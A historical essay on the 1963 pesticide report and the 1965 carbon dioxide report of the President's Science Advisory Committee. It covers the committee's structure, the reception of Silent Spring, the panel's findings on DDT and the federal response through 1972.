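# The 1963 pesticide report and the 1965 carbon dioxide report of the President's Science Advisory Committee as early risk warnings

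## Science advice to the president in the 1960s, and the dispute over what it achieved

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was a group of scientists and engineers from outside the government who advised the U.S. president part-time from 1957 to 1973. Much of its work concerned missiles, nuclear weapons and space, but in the 1960s it also issued two reports on slow damage to the environment. In *Use of Pesticides* (1963), the committee told President Kennedy that the country should aim to stop using pesticides that stay poisonous for years. In *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), it told President Johnson, among other things, that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas was building up in the air and might alter the climate. In *Science under the Trump Administration in Historical Perspective, Part I* (2018), the historian Zuoyue Wang calls the pesticide report a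 landmark and credits the later one with sounding the alarm on climate change. How much either report changed, and why neither changed more, is disputed.

### The committee

In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, President Eisenhower created PSAC by enlarging an existing science committee and moving it into the White House. That committee had been part of the Office of Defense Mobilization since 1951, with several layers of officials between it and the president. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel (1974), in *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, describe eighteen members on staggered four-year terms who met in Washington for two days each month. The science adviser, a full-time presidential aide, chaired the meetings. Jerome Wiesner held the post in 1963 and Donald Hornig in 1965. From 1962 the adviser also had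 a permanent staff of about a dozen scientists, the Office of Science and Technology.

Most of the committee's members came from physics, chemistry and engineering. The 1963 report lists sixteen members, only two of whom held posts in medicine or biology. The 1965 report lists fifteen, none with a post in meteorology or oceanography. The committee therefore had to get much of its expertise on pesticides and climate from outsiders.

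The committee was useful to a president mainly as a check on the departments. Primack and von Hippel write in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of the same 1974 book, that information in a large bureaucracy passes upward through officials who can each delete something. A professor with a secure job elsewhere had less reason to tell the president what a department wanted him to hear. This independence was limited because presidents tended to pick advisers whose politics resembled their own.

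### From a panel's draft to a published report

Panels did most of the detailed work. In *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, Richard Garwin (2012) recalls about a dozen panels at any one time, each with ten to fifteen people, usually including one or two PSAC members. Some panels, mostly military ones, met for years. For other subjects, the science adviser appointed temporary panels that broke up after reporting.

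The pesticide panel was a temporary one. Garwin, then in his first term on the committee, had circulated the magazine articles that became Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* and pressed for an inquiry. Wiesner set up the panel some months later, after Kennedy had voiced concern, and appointed Colin MacLeod, a professor of medicine and a PSAC member, to chair it. The other members were two more PSAC members, four university scientists, the director of a state agricultural experiment station and a conservationist from the Massachusetts Audubon Society. The nine met several times over eight months, heard from officials and company scientists, and wrote a draft. The full committee reviewed the draft before it went to the president.

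The carbon dioxide panel ranked lower in the advisory structure. It was one of eleven subpanels of the Environmental Pollution Panel, the fourteen-member body under the mathematician John Tukey that produced the 1965 report. Subpanel members gave, on average, several weeks of their time. Roger Revelle, who chaired the carbon dioxide subpanel, also sat on Tukey's panel, but none of the subpanel's five scientists sat on PSAC. MacLeod, by then deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology, supervised the whole study.

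According to *Toward an Open Advisory System*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, advisory reports stayed confidential unless the White House or an agency decided to release them. A PSAC panel on the safety of underground nuclear tests explicitly recommended publishing its report, but the government kept it secret. Eisenhower had likewise refused to give a report on military preparedness to Senator Lyndon Johnson, who would have the same power to refuse when he became president. Kennedy and Johnson did release the two environmental reports, so suppression did not cause whatever went wrong afterwards. They released them with nearly the same sentence, citing the general interest of the subject, and the Government Printing Office sold the first for 15 cents and the second for $1.25.

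### Advice without authority

PSAC could make recommendations, but it could not give orders to agencies, pay for programmes or issue regulations. *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975), the Eisenhower Library's guide to the committee's papers, notes that the committee had no operating responsibilities. The permanent staff was similarly limited. In *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 2 of 1962*, Kennedy (1962) wrote that the director of the new Office of Science and Technology would advise and assist as the president might request.

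Presidents sometimes rejected the committee's advice. Hornig remembered that it had advised Kennedy against a Moon landing because of the cost. *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser*, in Physics Today, includes this story among other cases of rejected advice. Not everyone near the president knew the committee existed. Garwin reported in a 1969 letter, which he reprints, that a former member of the national security staff had never heard of PSAC, despite having worked on Vietnam while three of its panels were studying the war.

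Observers disagree about when the committee's influence peaked. Harvey Brooks, who sat on the committee, gives the general view in *Issues in High-Level Science Advising* that its influence was greatest from 1958 until Kennedy's death in November 1963. The historian Alex Roland, introducing Robert Lester's *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961* (1986), puts the peak earlier, under Eisenhower. In his account, Kennedy talked often with Wiesner but cared less for staff work, and Johnson found the committee elitist. The pesticide report came near the peak by Brooks's dating, but after the decline had begun by Roland's. The carbon dioxide report came after the peak in both accounts.

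### Who could act

For pesticides, the power to act lay with three departments, and the 1963 report sets out how they divided it.

A company with a new pesticide had to register it with the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) before selling it across state lines. The USDA alone decided on products for lawns, mothproofing and other uses apart from food crops. For use on food crops, the company had to name each crop and supply data on effectiveness and toxicity. The USDA could register the product at once if it left no residue. Otherwise, it waited for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, to set a tolerance, the legal limit on pesticide residue in food. When there were no human data, the FDA's rule was to allow one hundredth of the lowest level that had any effect on the most sensitive test animal.

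The third department, Interior, was responsible for protecting wild animals through its Fish and Wildlife Service. But registration existed mainly to protect people and domestic animals, and the pesticide panel had to ask that Interior take an active part in reviewing products that might harm fish and birds.

This arrangement had large gaps. If Agriculture refused a registration, the company could demand one "under protest". The law required the department to grant it, and buyers could not tell from the label. The federal government had almost no control over how people used a product after it was sold, except in its own spraying programmes, which covered more than four million acres in 1962. A review board examined those programmes, but its members came from the departments that ran them, and it had never recommended stopping one. Agriculture's duties also conflicted. As Primack and von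 Hippel point out in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, the law required it both to promote farming and to regulate the chemicals that farmers used.

Carbon dioxide had no comparable system of regulation. Companies did not need a federal registration that considered how their coal or oil would affect the atmosphere, so even an official who fully accepted the 1965 report's warning had no existing permit to refuse.

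### The two reports

*Use of Pesticides*, a 25-page pamphlet, first describes how pesticides had improved harvests and helped control diseases such as malaria. It then covers their hazards, pest control without chemicals, and how regulation worked, and ends with recommendations to named departments. The panel worried most about persistent pesticides, such as DDT and dieldrin, which stay toxic in the environment for years. It offered ways to reduce the risk but wrote that "in the end society must decide".

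*Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, the 1965 report, is more than ten times as long as the 1963 pesticide report. It covers sewers, animal wastes, detergents, polluted soil and many other subjects. The full treatment of carbon dioxide is in Appendix Y4, which runs about 23 pages between an appendix on pollution surveys and one on solid wastes. Revelle wrote the appendix with Wallace Broecker and Harmon Craig, both university earth scientists; Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography; and Joseph Smagorinsky of the Weather Bureau.

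Appendix Y4 is based on the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through carbon dioxide almost unhindered and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of that radiation and sends some of it back down, so more of the gas should warm the air near the surface. The panel noted that water vapour absorbs some of the same wavelengths, which at middle latitudes cuts the effect of carbon dioxide to about half of what it would be in perfectly dry air. The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin and the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had each already proposed around 1900 that changes in carbon dioxide could change the climate.

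Both reports give concentrations in parts per million. For gases, this means parts by volume. The carbon dioxide panel took the 1950 level as 300 parts per million, or 300 molecules of carbon dioxide in every million molecules of air, which is 0.03 percent. Pesticide residues are measured by weight, so one part per million of DDT in body fat means one milligram of DDT per kilogram of fat.

### What counts as action

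The claim that little action followed these reports is ambiguous, because a government can respond by paying for studies, by changing how its own offices work, or by forcing people outside it to stop doing something. The table gives an example of each level of response.

| Level of response | What it involves | Pesticides | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and monitoring | Agencies pay for measurements and studies | A network to track residues in air, water, soil, wildlife and people | Continued measurement of the gas in the air |
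| Administrative change | Agencies alter their own programmes, reviews and procedures | Less federal spraying with persistent chemicals | Forecasts of the gas as a routine part of energy planning |
| Binding limits | Law or regulation restrains companies, farmers or consumers | A ban on the sale of DDT | A legal cap on emissions from power stations |

An act of Congress that pays for a survey still counts as research and monitoring, so a new statute does not automatically belong in the bottom row.

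How fast the government seems to have moved depends on whether one looks at orders to agencies or at changes in pesticide use. On the day he released the pesticide report, Kennedy announced that he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations and prepare legislation, so the administrative response began before the report was public. But Primack and von Hippel reckon that it took another decade of effort to curb the commercial misuse of persistent pesticides. In his letter of November 1965, Johnson asked for less than Kennedy had, telling the agencies to consider the 1965 report's recommendations and report back to him.

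The scale applies to the advice as well as to the response. The pesticide panel asked for action at every level, from surveys of pesticide residues in human fat to the eventual elimination of persistent toxic pesticides. If a panel asks only for research, a government can follow all of its advice without restricting anyone, and it would be odd to say that the government had ignored the panel.

### Four explanations

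Four accounts of the record are in circulation. They can be true together, and an account that fits pesticides may fail for carbon dioxide.

One view is that the warnings worked, but slowly. Primack and von Hippel present the pesticide report as a success. They credit it and the 1965 report with starting to turn federal policy away from mass eradication campaigns, and they think the pesticide report weakened resistance within the government to later steps. On this view, a lag of some years between advice and law is normal, and the critics judged the results too soon.

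Another explanation, which applies mostly to carbon dioxide, concerns the advice itself. In a critical version, scientists who described a change to the whole atmosphere should have asked for limits on its cause. A more sympathetic version is that waiting was reasonable, because the panel stated plainly that it could not yet make "a useful prediction" of the size or nature of the effects on climate.

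A third account attributes the weakness to the advisers' position. While the pesticide panel was at work, Agriculture Department officials described a plan to spray Norfolk, Virginia, with a persistent chemical considerably more toxic than DDT to try to wipe out a beetle. The panel objected vigorously, but the department sprayed on schedule.

The last explanation is that industry was to blame. According to *Scientist as Messenger*, by the advocacy group SEHN, pesticide makers threatened to sue Carson's publishers and then joined with the Department of Agriculture in a campaign to discredit her and her book. Primack and von Hippel also record that chemical industry spokesmen heaped abuse on the book. The industry was clearly hostile, but that doesn't show that it blocked regulation, and it is no evidence of what coal and oil companies did after 1965.

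## The 1963 report on pesticides

The inquiry behind the 1963 report began with three magazine excerpts from *Silent Spring*, by Rachel Carson, a biologist who wrote popular books about nature. The *New Yorker* printed the first on 16 June 1962. According to Stoll's *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring* (2012), the controversy was in the headlines by late July, two months before the book went on sale on 27 September.

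### *Silent Spring* and its reviewers

According to her biographer Linda Lear in *Rachel Carson and the Awakening of Environmental Consciousness*, Carson argued that people were fatally tampering with nature by recklessly misusing pesticides, above all DDT. DDT lasts for years and travels in air and water. Animals absorb it from their surroundings, and people then take it in with milk, eggs, meat and fish. Primack and von Hippel write in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* that Carson saw it might be too late to do anything about DDT if it later proved harmful to people. She wanted scientists to test whether pesticides cause cancer, genetic damage and birth defects. She also attacked the Agriculture Department's campaigns to wipe out whole insect species, and suggested that many entomologists defended chemicals because chemical companies paid for their research.

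*Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring* (Krupke, Prasad and Anelli, 2007) describes how scientists received Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. The harshest reviews came from two nutritionists. William Darby wrote of "the ignorance of those writing on the subject", and Fredrick Stare saw no evidence in the book that justified calling Carson a scientist. I. L. Baldwin's review in *Science* was milder, but complained that she had left out the benefits of pesticides. Baldwin also reported that most scientists who knew the field felt the danger was slight. As Primack and von Hippel point out, he did not explain the basis for that feeling, given that nobody had done the tests Carson was asking for.

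Ecologists and wildlife biologists were kinder to Carson's book. One of them, Cole, called it a highly partisan selection of examples but thought its errors infrequent and trivial. Another, F. R. Fosberg, asked why ecologists had had no say in decisions to treat millions of acres with poison. In 1964 a reviewer named Davis came closest to auditing the book by checking 23 of its more striking examples and figures. He found the facts "essentially correct", though Carson had selected heavily and her interpretation was sometimes "rather elastic". One would expect an author to exaggerate in the striking examples, so his check is good evidence that the book's facts were reliable, but weaker evidence for her conclusions.

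Baldwin referred his readers to two National Academy of Sciences committees for a careful review of the evidence. He had chaired one and Darby the other. In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, Primack and von Hippel call the committees' reports brief, superficial and undocumented. Baldwin's committee gave two pages to wildlife losses from pest control in agriculture and seems to have avoided the question of how persistent chemicals build up in food chains. Its rules excluded anything the relevant subcommittee had not approved unanimously, and several members had close ties to the Agriculture Department or to pesticide makers. Primack and von Hippel think the government would probably have gone on relying on these reports without a new inquiry.

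### The panel's inquiry

Garwin pressed for a PSAC inquiry at the first monthly meeting after the *New Yorker* articles appeared. Kennedy took a question on the subject on 29 August, near the end of a press conference mostly about Berlin, Cuba and nuclear tests. The transcript, Kennedy's *The President's News Conference* (1962), shows that a reporter asked whether he had considered having the Department of Agriculture or the Public Health Service look more closely at the long-range effects of DDT. Kennedy replied that they were already examining the matter, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". The exchange lasted less than half a minute, and he did not mention PSAC. The PSAC panel later criticised the work of the Department of Agriculture and of the department that included the Public Health Service.

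The printed report lists a Panel on the Use of Pesticides, whereas the Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* attributes the inquiry to a separate PSAC panel, the Life Sciences Panel. The pesticide panel's nine members included James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty. None of the nine worked for a federal department or a pesticide company.

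The panel called Carson as a consultant and spent most of a day with her. Members told Primack and von Hippel that she seemed much more moderate and sensible than the dramatic passages of her book had led them to expect. The Agriculture Department's witnesses impressed the panel less. One member recalled that they treated pesticide use as all-or-nothing and refused to discuss the merits and drawbacks of particular chemicals. Scientists from the chemical companies stressed that their products were safe and had cost a great deal to develop.

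The department's refusal left out the comparison the panel most needed, between chemicals that break down in days and those that stay in the soil for years. A farmer can kill the same insect with either, and a general defence of pesticides gives no reason to prefer the persistent ones. The panel reviewed the chemicals by class, and in several cases individually, and soon reached a consensus that Primack and von Hippel describe as sharply different from prevailing opinion in government and industry. Kennedy reportedly kept asking about the panel's progress and urged it to hurry.

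### How much pesticide, and where it went

The President's Science Advisory Committee estimated that Americans used 350 million pounds of insecticide in 1962. They applied it to nearly 90 million acres, about one acre in twenty of the 48 contiguous states, averaging almost four pounds an acre. Weedkillers covered a similar area. Some land received both, so pesticides of all kinds reached about one acre in twelve. Cities and households accounted for about 45 million pounds a year, and Americans bought more than one aerosol "bug bomb" per household.

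DDT had spread well beyond the treated land. Researchers had found it in most major American rivers, in ground water, in migratory birds, and in the oil of fish living far out at sea. Americans who did not work with the chemical had an average of 12 parts per million of DDT and its breakdown products in their fat, compared with about 2 parts per million in England and Germany. The panel converted the American average to 100 to 200 milligrams per adult. Primack and von Hippel's later figure of about a gram looks much too high, because at 12 parts per million a person would need more than 80 kilograms of body fat to hold that much.

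The panel had less evidence about the other persistent pesticides. Dieldrin resembled DDT in its stability and solubility, and it had turned up in many American birds, fish and mammals and in the fat of people in southern England. The panel therefore predicted that surveys would find it in people and wildlife throughout most of the United States. Nobody had checked whether chlordane and heptachlor, which Americans also used in large quantities, accumulated in the human population.

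The evidence of harm to wildlife was much stronger. Bird mortality approached 80 percent in areas heavily treated with DDT against Dutch elm disease, with heptachlor against the fire ant, and with aldrin or dieldrin against the Japanese beetle. Some wildlife deaths resulted from carelessness, but others followed programmes carried out exactly as planned. The panel warned that because birds quickly move back into an emptied area, a treated site could kill one wave after another.

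Lower doses harmed fish. In New Brunswick, foresters sprayed half a pound of DDT an acre against the spruce budworm and nearly eliminated a whole year's young salmon in the Miramichi River in 1954 and again in 1956. DDT also killed the stream insects that young salmon eat. The insects had not returned two years later, and the surviving salmon were very thin. In British Columbia, a pound an acre killed almost all the coho salmon in at least four major streams, although the sprayers had taken care to avoid the streams.

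### Biological magnification

Biological magnification is the rise in a chemical's concentration from one step of a food chain to the next. It explains how a dose too small to matter in water or soil can kill an animal that never touched the spray. The President's Science Advisory Committee gave the example of TDE, a close relative of DDT, in Clear Lake, California.

The lake water contained 0.02 parts per million of TDE, and the plankton contained 5 parts per million, 250 times as much. The fish that depended on the plankton had hundreds to thousands of parts per million in their fat. Taking 1,000 as a round figure, that is 200 times the concentration in the plankton and 50,000 times the concentration in the water. Part of the increase from plankton to fish occurs because TDE collects in fat and the figure for fish is for fat alone. Grebes, diving birds that fed on the fish, died with somewhat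 smaller residues in their fat than the fish had.

The grebes show that the animal at the end of a food chain can be the one that dies even if the concentration does not rise at every step. The panel attributed this to differences in how much of a chemical each species can tolerate. A resistant species survives, stores the chemical and passes it on to a predator that may be more sensitive. The same thing happened on land in parts of Wisconsin and Michigan after spraying for Dutch elm disease. Earthworms ate fallen elm leaves coated with DDT and accumulated it without dying. Robins ate the worms and died, and their numbers fell drastically.

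The panel thought people were less exposed to this process. Most human food comes from a chain of only two or three links, and the government could control what entered at the start, for example by limiting residues in cattle feed to keep meat and milk within safe levels. Excessive residues in farm products therefore came only from accident or misuse. Wild animals, however, could get a damaging dose even when spraying followed recommended practice. If that is right, better label instructions could do a lot to protect people but little to protect robins, because protecting robins would require reducing the amount of the chemical in the environment.

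### What the panel knew about people

The panel was fairly reassuring about DDT's effects on human health. It wrote that the chemical's toxicity to people and other mammals was low, and that people who swallowed large amounts usually suffered no apparent ill effects. In one study, a small group of volunteers took up to 35 milligrams a day for months, until their fat held an average of 270 parts per million, more than twenty times the national average. Researchers saw nothing wrong with them over 18 months of "gross observation". But such a small, short study cannot detect a cancer that takes decades to appear, and the panel said that the limited clinical studies did not allow predictions of long-term effects, even for DDT.

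Dieldrin worried the panel more. Exposed workers had suffered tremors and convulsions, and in some of them the symptoms came back more than a month after their last contact. In FDA experiments, mice developed liver damage with as little as 0.5 parts per million of dieldrin in their diet, and 10 parts per million quadrupled the frequency of liver tumours. Researchers also fed dieldrin to several pregnant dogs and stopped when the puppies were born. All 14 nursing puppies died. The panel relied on small studies like this one because there were hardly any others on the effects of exposure before birth.

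The effects of pesticide mixtures were another unknown. Some pairs of organic phosphates, a class of insecticide that attacks the nervous system, had ten times the effect of either chemical alone. In early FDA results for DDT's chemical family, the combined effect was only the sum of the separate effects.

Pesticide misuse was already known to kill about 150 Americans a year, about half of them children poisoned by accident at home. Many poisonings involved organic phosphates, most of which break down quickly but are dangerous to handle. This complicates the case against persistent chemicals such as DDT, because farmers who gave them up might switch to chemicals more likely to kill farmworkers. The panel considered acute poisoning the easier problem to identify and control. It did not estimate how many poisonings or how much crop loss a switch away from persistent pesticides might cause.

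### Faults in the system of approval

According to the President's Science Advisory Committee, the government's judgments about whether pesticides worked were more reliable than its judgments about whether they were safe. The evidence on effectiveness came from well-designed experiments with proper controls and large enough samples, but the safety evidence was in some cases inadequate even to support the tolerances for residues on food.

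The FDA's one-hundredth rule worked only if experimenters had found the lowest dose with any effect on test animals, which meant lowering the dose until the effects disappeared. The FDA had set tolerances for dieldrin, aldrin, chlordane and a breakdown product of heptachlor even though nobody had done this. Suppose the lowest dose tested is 0.5 parts per million, and it causes damage. One hundredth of that is 0.005 parts per million. If a dose of 0.05 would also have caused damage, the real margin of safety is tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

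A tolerance was also easier to grant than to tighten, because the FDA lowered one only if it believed it could prove in court that the hazard was greater than previously thought. Its limits applied only to food that crossed state lines, and many states did no systematic testing. In some states that did, 3 percent of the fresh fruit and vegetables in wholesale markets had residues well above the federal limit.

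Better instruments had made it unclear what "zero" residue meant. The Agriculture Department could approve a pesticide for a crop on a "no residue" basis if experiments showed that none would remain, however toxic the chemical was. If a chemical was too toxic, the FDA could set a "zero tolerance", which forbade any residue. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, crops that had once passed as residue-free no longer did, and the FDA began in some cases to accept detectable amounts that it thought were too small to affect the body. The panel wanted the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem and suggest changes in the law.

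Registration "under protest", which let a company override a refusal, was the most obvious loophole. The panel agreed with the Agriculture Department that such registrations evaded the intent of the law. But it thought companies needed protection from arbitrary refusals, and suggested public hearings on their appeals. The panel did not say how many products had reached the market under protest, so its report does not show how much harm the loophole did.

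The review of the government's own spraying had a similar weakness. The review board's members came from the departments that did the spraying. The board referred technical questions to those departments' staffs and had never used outside consultants. It had persuaded agencies to add safeguards to many programmes, but it had little evidence. Federal programmes spent about $20 million on pest control in 1962, none of it on field studies of the effects on the environment.

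The panel also doubted the purpose of some of these programmes. Officials had eradicated the Mediterranean fruit fly from Florida three times, catching it soon after it arrived each time. Years of effort had failed to eradicate the gypsy moth, the fire ant, the Japanese beetle and the white-fringed beetle. The panel argued that keeping an established pest in check gave the same economic result with less chemical on less land. The Norfolk spraying, which the panel had objected to, was another attempt at eradication.

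### The recommendations

The panel grouped its advice under five letters. The table matches each group to the levels of response set out earlier.

| Group | Main proposals | Level of response |
|---|---|---|
| A. Measuring residues | Surveys of pesticides in human organs, fat and milk; a permanent monitoring network; money for state food testing | Research and monitoring |
| B. Making current practice safer | A review of tolerances; continuing outside scrutiny of pesticide uses and federal spraying; a steady reduction in persistent pesticides | Administrative change, leading to binding limits |
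| C. Research | Selective and short-lived chemicals; control without chemicals; longer and better toxicity tests; training in toxicology and ecology | Research and monitoring |
| D. Changes in the law | An end to protest registration; registration numbers on labels; legal protection for fish and wildlife; funds to study the effects of federal spraying | Mostly binding limits |
| E. Public education | Government programmes explaining the uses and dangers of pesticides | Administrative change |

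Group B contains the two boldest ideas, one of which was a new standard of proof. The panel wanted a permanent body or procedure that would review pesticide uses and restrict or refuse them on a basis of "reasonable doubt" of safety. Doubt would then favour restriction, whereas the FDA's existing practice favoured the manufacturer by leaving an established tolerance alone unless the agency thought it could win in court. The panel did not define how much doubt was reasonable, and it left the government to work out who would decide.

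As a first step, the panel wrote, federal agencies "might restrict" the wide-scale use of persistent insecticides, except where they were needed to control disease-carrying insects, and should press the states to do the same. It added, "Elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal." The goal is clear, but the panel set no deadline and did not list the chemicals to be eliminated. An agency could truthfully claim to follow the advice by cutting its own spraying a little each year, even if farmers kept buying DDT.

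Two other strong proposals appear in the body of the report but not among the numbered recommendations, so an official working through the list could easily have missed them. The panel believed that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, not Agriculture, should decide on registrations clearly related to health, such as those for mothproofing and household sprays. In the list, the panel asked only that the departments "review and define their roles". It left out its other proposal, that the government publish all the data behind registrations and tolerances so that other scientists could check them.

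Group C was more detailed. The panel wanted toxicity tests to cover at least two generations in at least two species of warm-blooded animal, and to look for birth defects, tumours, and interactions with common drugs such as sedatives. It also asked the government to keep shifting research money away from chemicals that kill a broad range of insects. Its complaint that biological control had received little attention fits a count by Krupke and colleagues, who found that of 361 articles in the 1962 volume of the *Journal of Economic Entomology*, 127 dealt with chemical control and 16 with control by living organisms.

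The panel acknowledged the limits of the alternatives to pesticides. Since 1888 the Agriculture Department had imported more than 500 species of insect-destroying organisms, but only about 36 had even partly succeeded. A parasite that killed all its hosts would starve, so natural enemies usually leave enough pests alive to damage a crop. Newer methods looked more promising. Releasing sterile males had eliminated the screwworm fly from Florida, but nobody had yet investigated the technique extensively for other insects.

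### How far the report vindicated Carson

People often describe the 1963 report as a complete confirmation of *Silent Spring*. In a 1998 account reproduced on the history website All Our Yesterdays (2025), G. MacDonald wrote that the report "confirmed every point" highlighted in the book. This view dates from the week the report was published. According to the Environment & Society Portal, Carson and the press took the report as a vindication, and foreign reviewers of the book later often mentioned that Kennedy's panel had substantiated it.

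Some early coverage also made the report sound stronger than it was. The Harvard Crimson, relying on the *New York Times*, reported that the scientists had found that pesticides were causing "needless danger to public health" and wanted the Secretary of the Interior to take charge of the wildlife problem. The panel had written that pesticides "may eventually affect human health" and asked only that the Secretary take an active part in reviewing registrations.

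The panel mentions *Silent Spring* once, in the last recommendation, where it says that people were generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until the book appeared. This pays tribute to Carson's effect on the public but leaves open whether any particular claim of hers was correct. The panel did not set out to check the book point by point.

On several matters the report is closer to Carson's critics than to Silent Spring, which warned, in Lear's summary, of a threat to the continuation of life. The report opens with the benefits that Baldwin had accused Carson of leaving out: bigger harvests, cheaper food, and progress against malaria, typhus and yellow fever. It says pesticide use must continue. It describes the residues in food shipped between states as low and rarely above the legal limits, and the toxicity of DDT to people as low.

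The reassurance about food is weaker than it looks because it depends on the tolerances, the legal limits on residues. The panel found that some tolerances rested on inadequate evidence, so a residue within the legal limit was not necessarily safe. It named seven common chemicals whose limits needed review first, including dieldrin, chlordane and parathion.

Carson and the panel agreed on most points that mattered for policy. Both held that persistent chemicals were spreading through the environment and concentrating in food chains, and that nobody had properly tested the effects of small doses over a lifetime. Both criticised the big eradication campaigns. Carson called the one against the fire ant "thoroughly detrimental", while the panel wrote more mildly that the approach had failed. Testifying before the Senate in June 1963, Carson called for strict control of aerial spraying and for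 reducing and eventually eliminating persistent pesticides. Eliminating them was already the panel's stated goal.

Daniel Greenberg, a journalist at *Science* whom Krupke and colleagues quote, thought it fair to say that Carson had gone beyond the scientific evidence to shock. But he called the report a "fairly thorough-going vindication" of her thesis, which he took to be that people were using huge quantities of pesticide with little regard for side effects. His claim about the report is more limited than MacDonald's, and the text of the report supports it.

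Darby, another critic, did not change his mind. He told the same round of Senate hearings that persistent pesticides posed no health hazard when properly used, and that the country needed better education and monitoring more than restrictive laws. The panel had also recommended education and monitoring, so an official who agreed with Darby could follow much of its advice without restricting any chemical.

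## The case that the pesticide warning worked: federal action from 1963 to 1972

Primack and von Hippel tell the history of the 1963 pesticide report under the heading "A Success Story" in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, to offset the more disillusioning cases in their next four chapters. When Wiesner asked the Senate in 1963 to keep funding his office, he singled out the report as an example of how the office did its job.

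There is a good case that the warning worked. Until 1963, presidents who asked about pesticides got their advice from the department that promoted them, and the National Academy's committees gave them little reason to doubt it. The panel gave Kennedy independent advice, and he endorsed it on the day he published it. Within a year the departments had changed their procedures and Congress had closed the most obvious loophole in the registration law. The panel had asked for an "orderly reduction" in persistent pesticides, and Americans used nearly two-thirds less DDT in 1972 than in 1963. At the end of 1972 the government ended almost all of DDT's remaining uses on crops. On this view, nine years was a reasonable time for the country to give up a chemical it had sprayed by the tens of millions of pounds.

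### The first fourteen months

A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on pesticides on 16 May 1963, the day after Kennedy released the report. The timing was a coincidence. According to the Environment & Society Portal, Ribicoff had announced the hearings on 4 April, the day after CBS broadcast a documentary on *Silent Spring*. Five senators attended Carson's session on 4 June, as the transcript in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Interagency Coordination in Environmental Hazards* (1963) shows, and Ribicoff greeted her as "the lady who started all this". The subcommittee did not issue its own report until July 1966.

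The departments moved faster. Between 27 March and 8 April 1964, the secretaries of Agriculture, Interior, and Health, Education, and Welfare signed an agreement "to give effect to" the panel's recommendations on registration and tolerances. The text appears in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Administration of Pesticide Laws and Regulations* (1964), the record of a hearing that May. Each week, Agriculture would send the other two departments a list of proposed registrations, and Health, Education, and Welfare would send a list of proposed tolerances. A department would have a week to raise doubts, which would delay the decision by three more weeks. If the departments' scientists still disagreed, the secretary who already had authority over the matter would decide.

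Interior could now learn of products that might kill fish before Agriculture registered them, as the panel had wanted, but it could only delay them. The agreement also made any department that wanted a proposal rejected supply "appropriate scientific evidence". The panel had wanted "reasonable doubt" of safety to be enough, so the departments' rule on the burden of proof was close to the opposite of its advice.

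On 12 May 1964, a new law ended registration "under protest", terminated the existing protest registrations and allowed Agriculture to require registration numbers on labels. M. R. Clarkson, a senior official in the department's research service, told the House committee that companies had used the protest procedure only "on rare occasions", so the reform can't have removed many products. It mattered more for future disputes, because it set up a procedure for settling them. The panel deserves only part of the credit, because Agriculture had already complained about the loophole and recommended the numbers on labels.

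Clarkson also described a case that showed how awkward zero limits had become. Chemists using new methods, reliable to one hundredth of a part per million, had found the persistent pesticide heptachlor in milk from a few dairies in the Maryland area. The cows had eaten alfalfa from fields that farmers had treated legally the previous autumn. The law allowed no heptachlor in milk, so the Department of Agriculture cancelled that use. W. R. Poage, the Texas congressman presiding, thought this absurd. He drank some Washington tap water, which he was sure also contained heptachlor, and said it would not kill him. By then the departments had followed the panel's advice and asked the National Academy to review "zero tolerance" and "no residue", and the Academy was assembling a group of experts.

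In July 1964 the Johnson administration asked Congress for another $29 million for the Department of Agriculture's work on pesticides, bringing the total to $69 million. In a letter printed in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Agriculture Appropriations for 1965* (1964), the budget director attributed the programme to the secretary's study of the PSAC report. The programme's long-term aim was the "eventual elimination of the need for using hazardous chemicals" in farming. The panel had wanted to eliminate the use itself, whereas the administration's version let farmers keep using the chemicals until researchers found something better.

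The proposed spending fits that reading. Only $700,000 of the $29 million was for the account that covered pest control and pesticide registration. Most of the rest was for research, and the department planned to spend more than half of its research service's new programme money on biological controls, other non-chemical methods and pest-resistant crops. Here too the panel reinforced an existing trend. Clarkson said the department had been shifting its research towards alternatives since 1955, and that research on alternatives already made up two-thirds of its work on insect pests.

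### The recommendations one by one

For later years, the main official record is two documents from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took over pesticide registration from the Department of Agriculture on 2 December 1970. *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) lists government actions with their dates. It was an appendix to *DDT* (1975), a much longer review for Congress. The table combines both documents with the 1964 hearings.

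| Recommendation | What followed | Date | Level of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey pesticides in people | A national survey of residues in body fat | Fiscal year 1970 | Research and monitoring |
| Create a monitoring network | National Pesticide Monitoring Program, with published results for fish | By 1969 | Research and monitoring |
| Study "zero tolerance" | National Academy agreed to a review | By May 1964 | Research and monitoring |
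| Shift research to safer methods | Request for $29 million more | July 1964 | Research and monitoring |
| Define the departments' roles | Agreement among three departments | March to April 1964 | Administrative change |
| Restrict federal use of persistent pesticides | Interior told its bureaus to avoid DDT's chemical family where substitutes existed | 1964 | Administrative change |
| Educate the public | Request for $2.3 million more for Agriculture's extension work | July 1964 | Administrative change |
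| End protest registration; number the labels | Amendment to the pesticide law | 12 May 1964 | Binding limits |
| Eliminate persistent pesticides | Cancellation of DDT, a few uses at a time | November 1967 to June 1972 | Binding limits |
| Protect fish and wildlife by law | New pesticide act covering harm to the environment | 21 October 1972 | Binding limits |
| Restrict pesticides on "reasonable doubt" | The 1972 act told EPA to weigh risks against benefits | 1972 | Not adopted |

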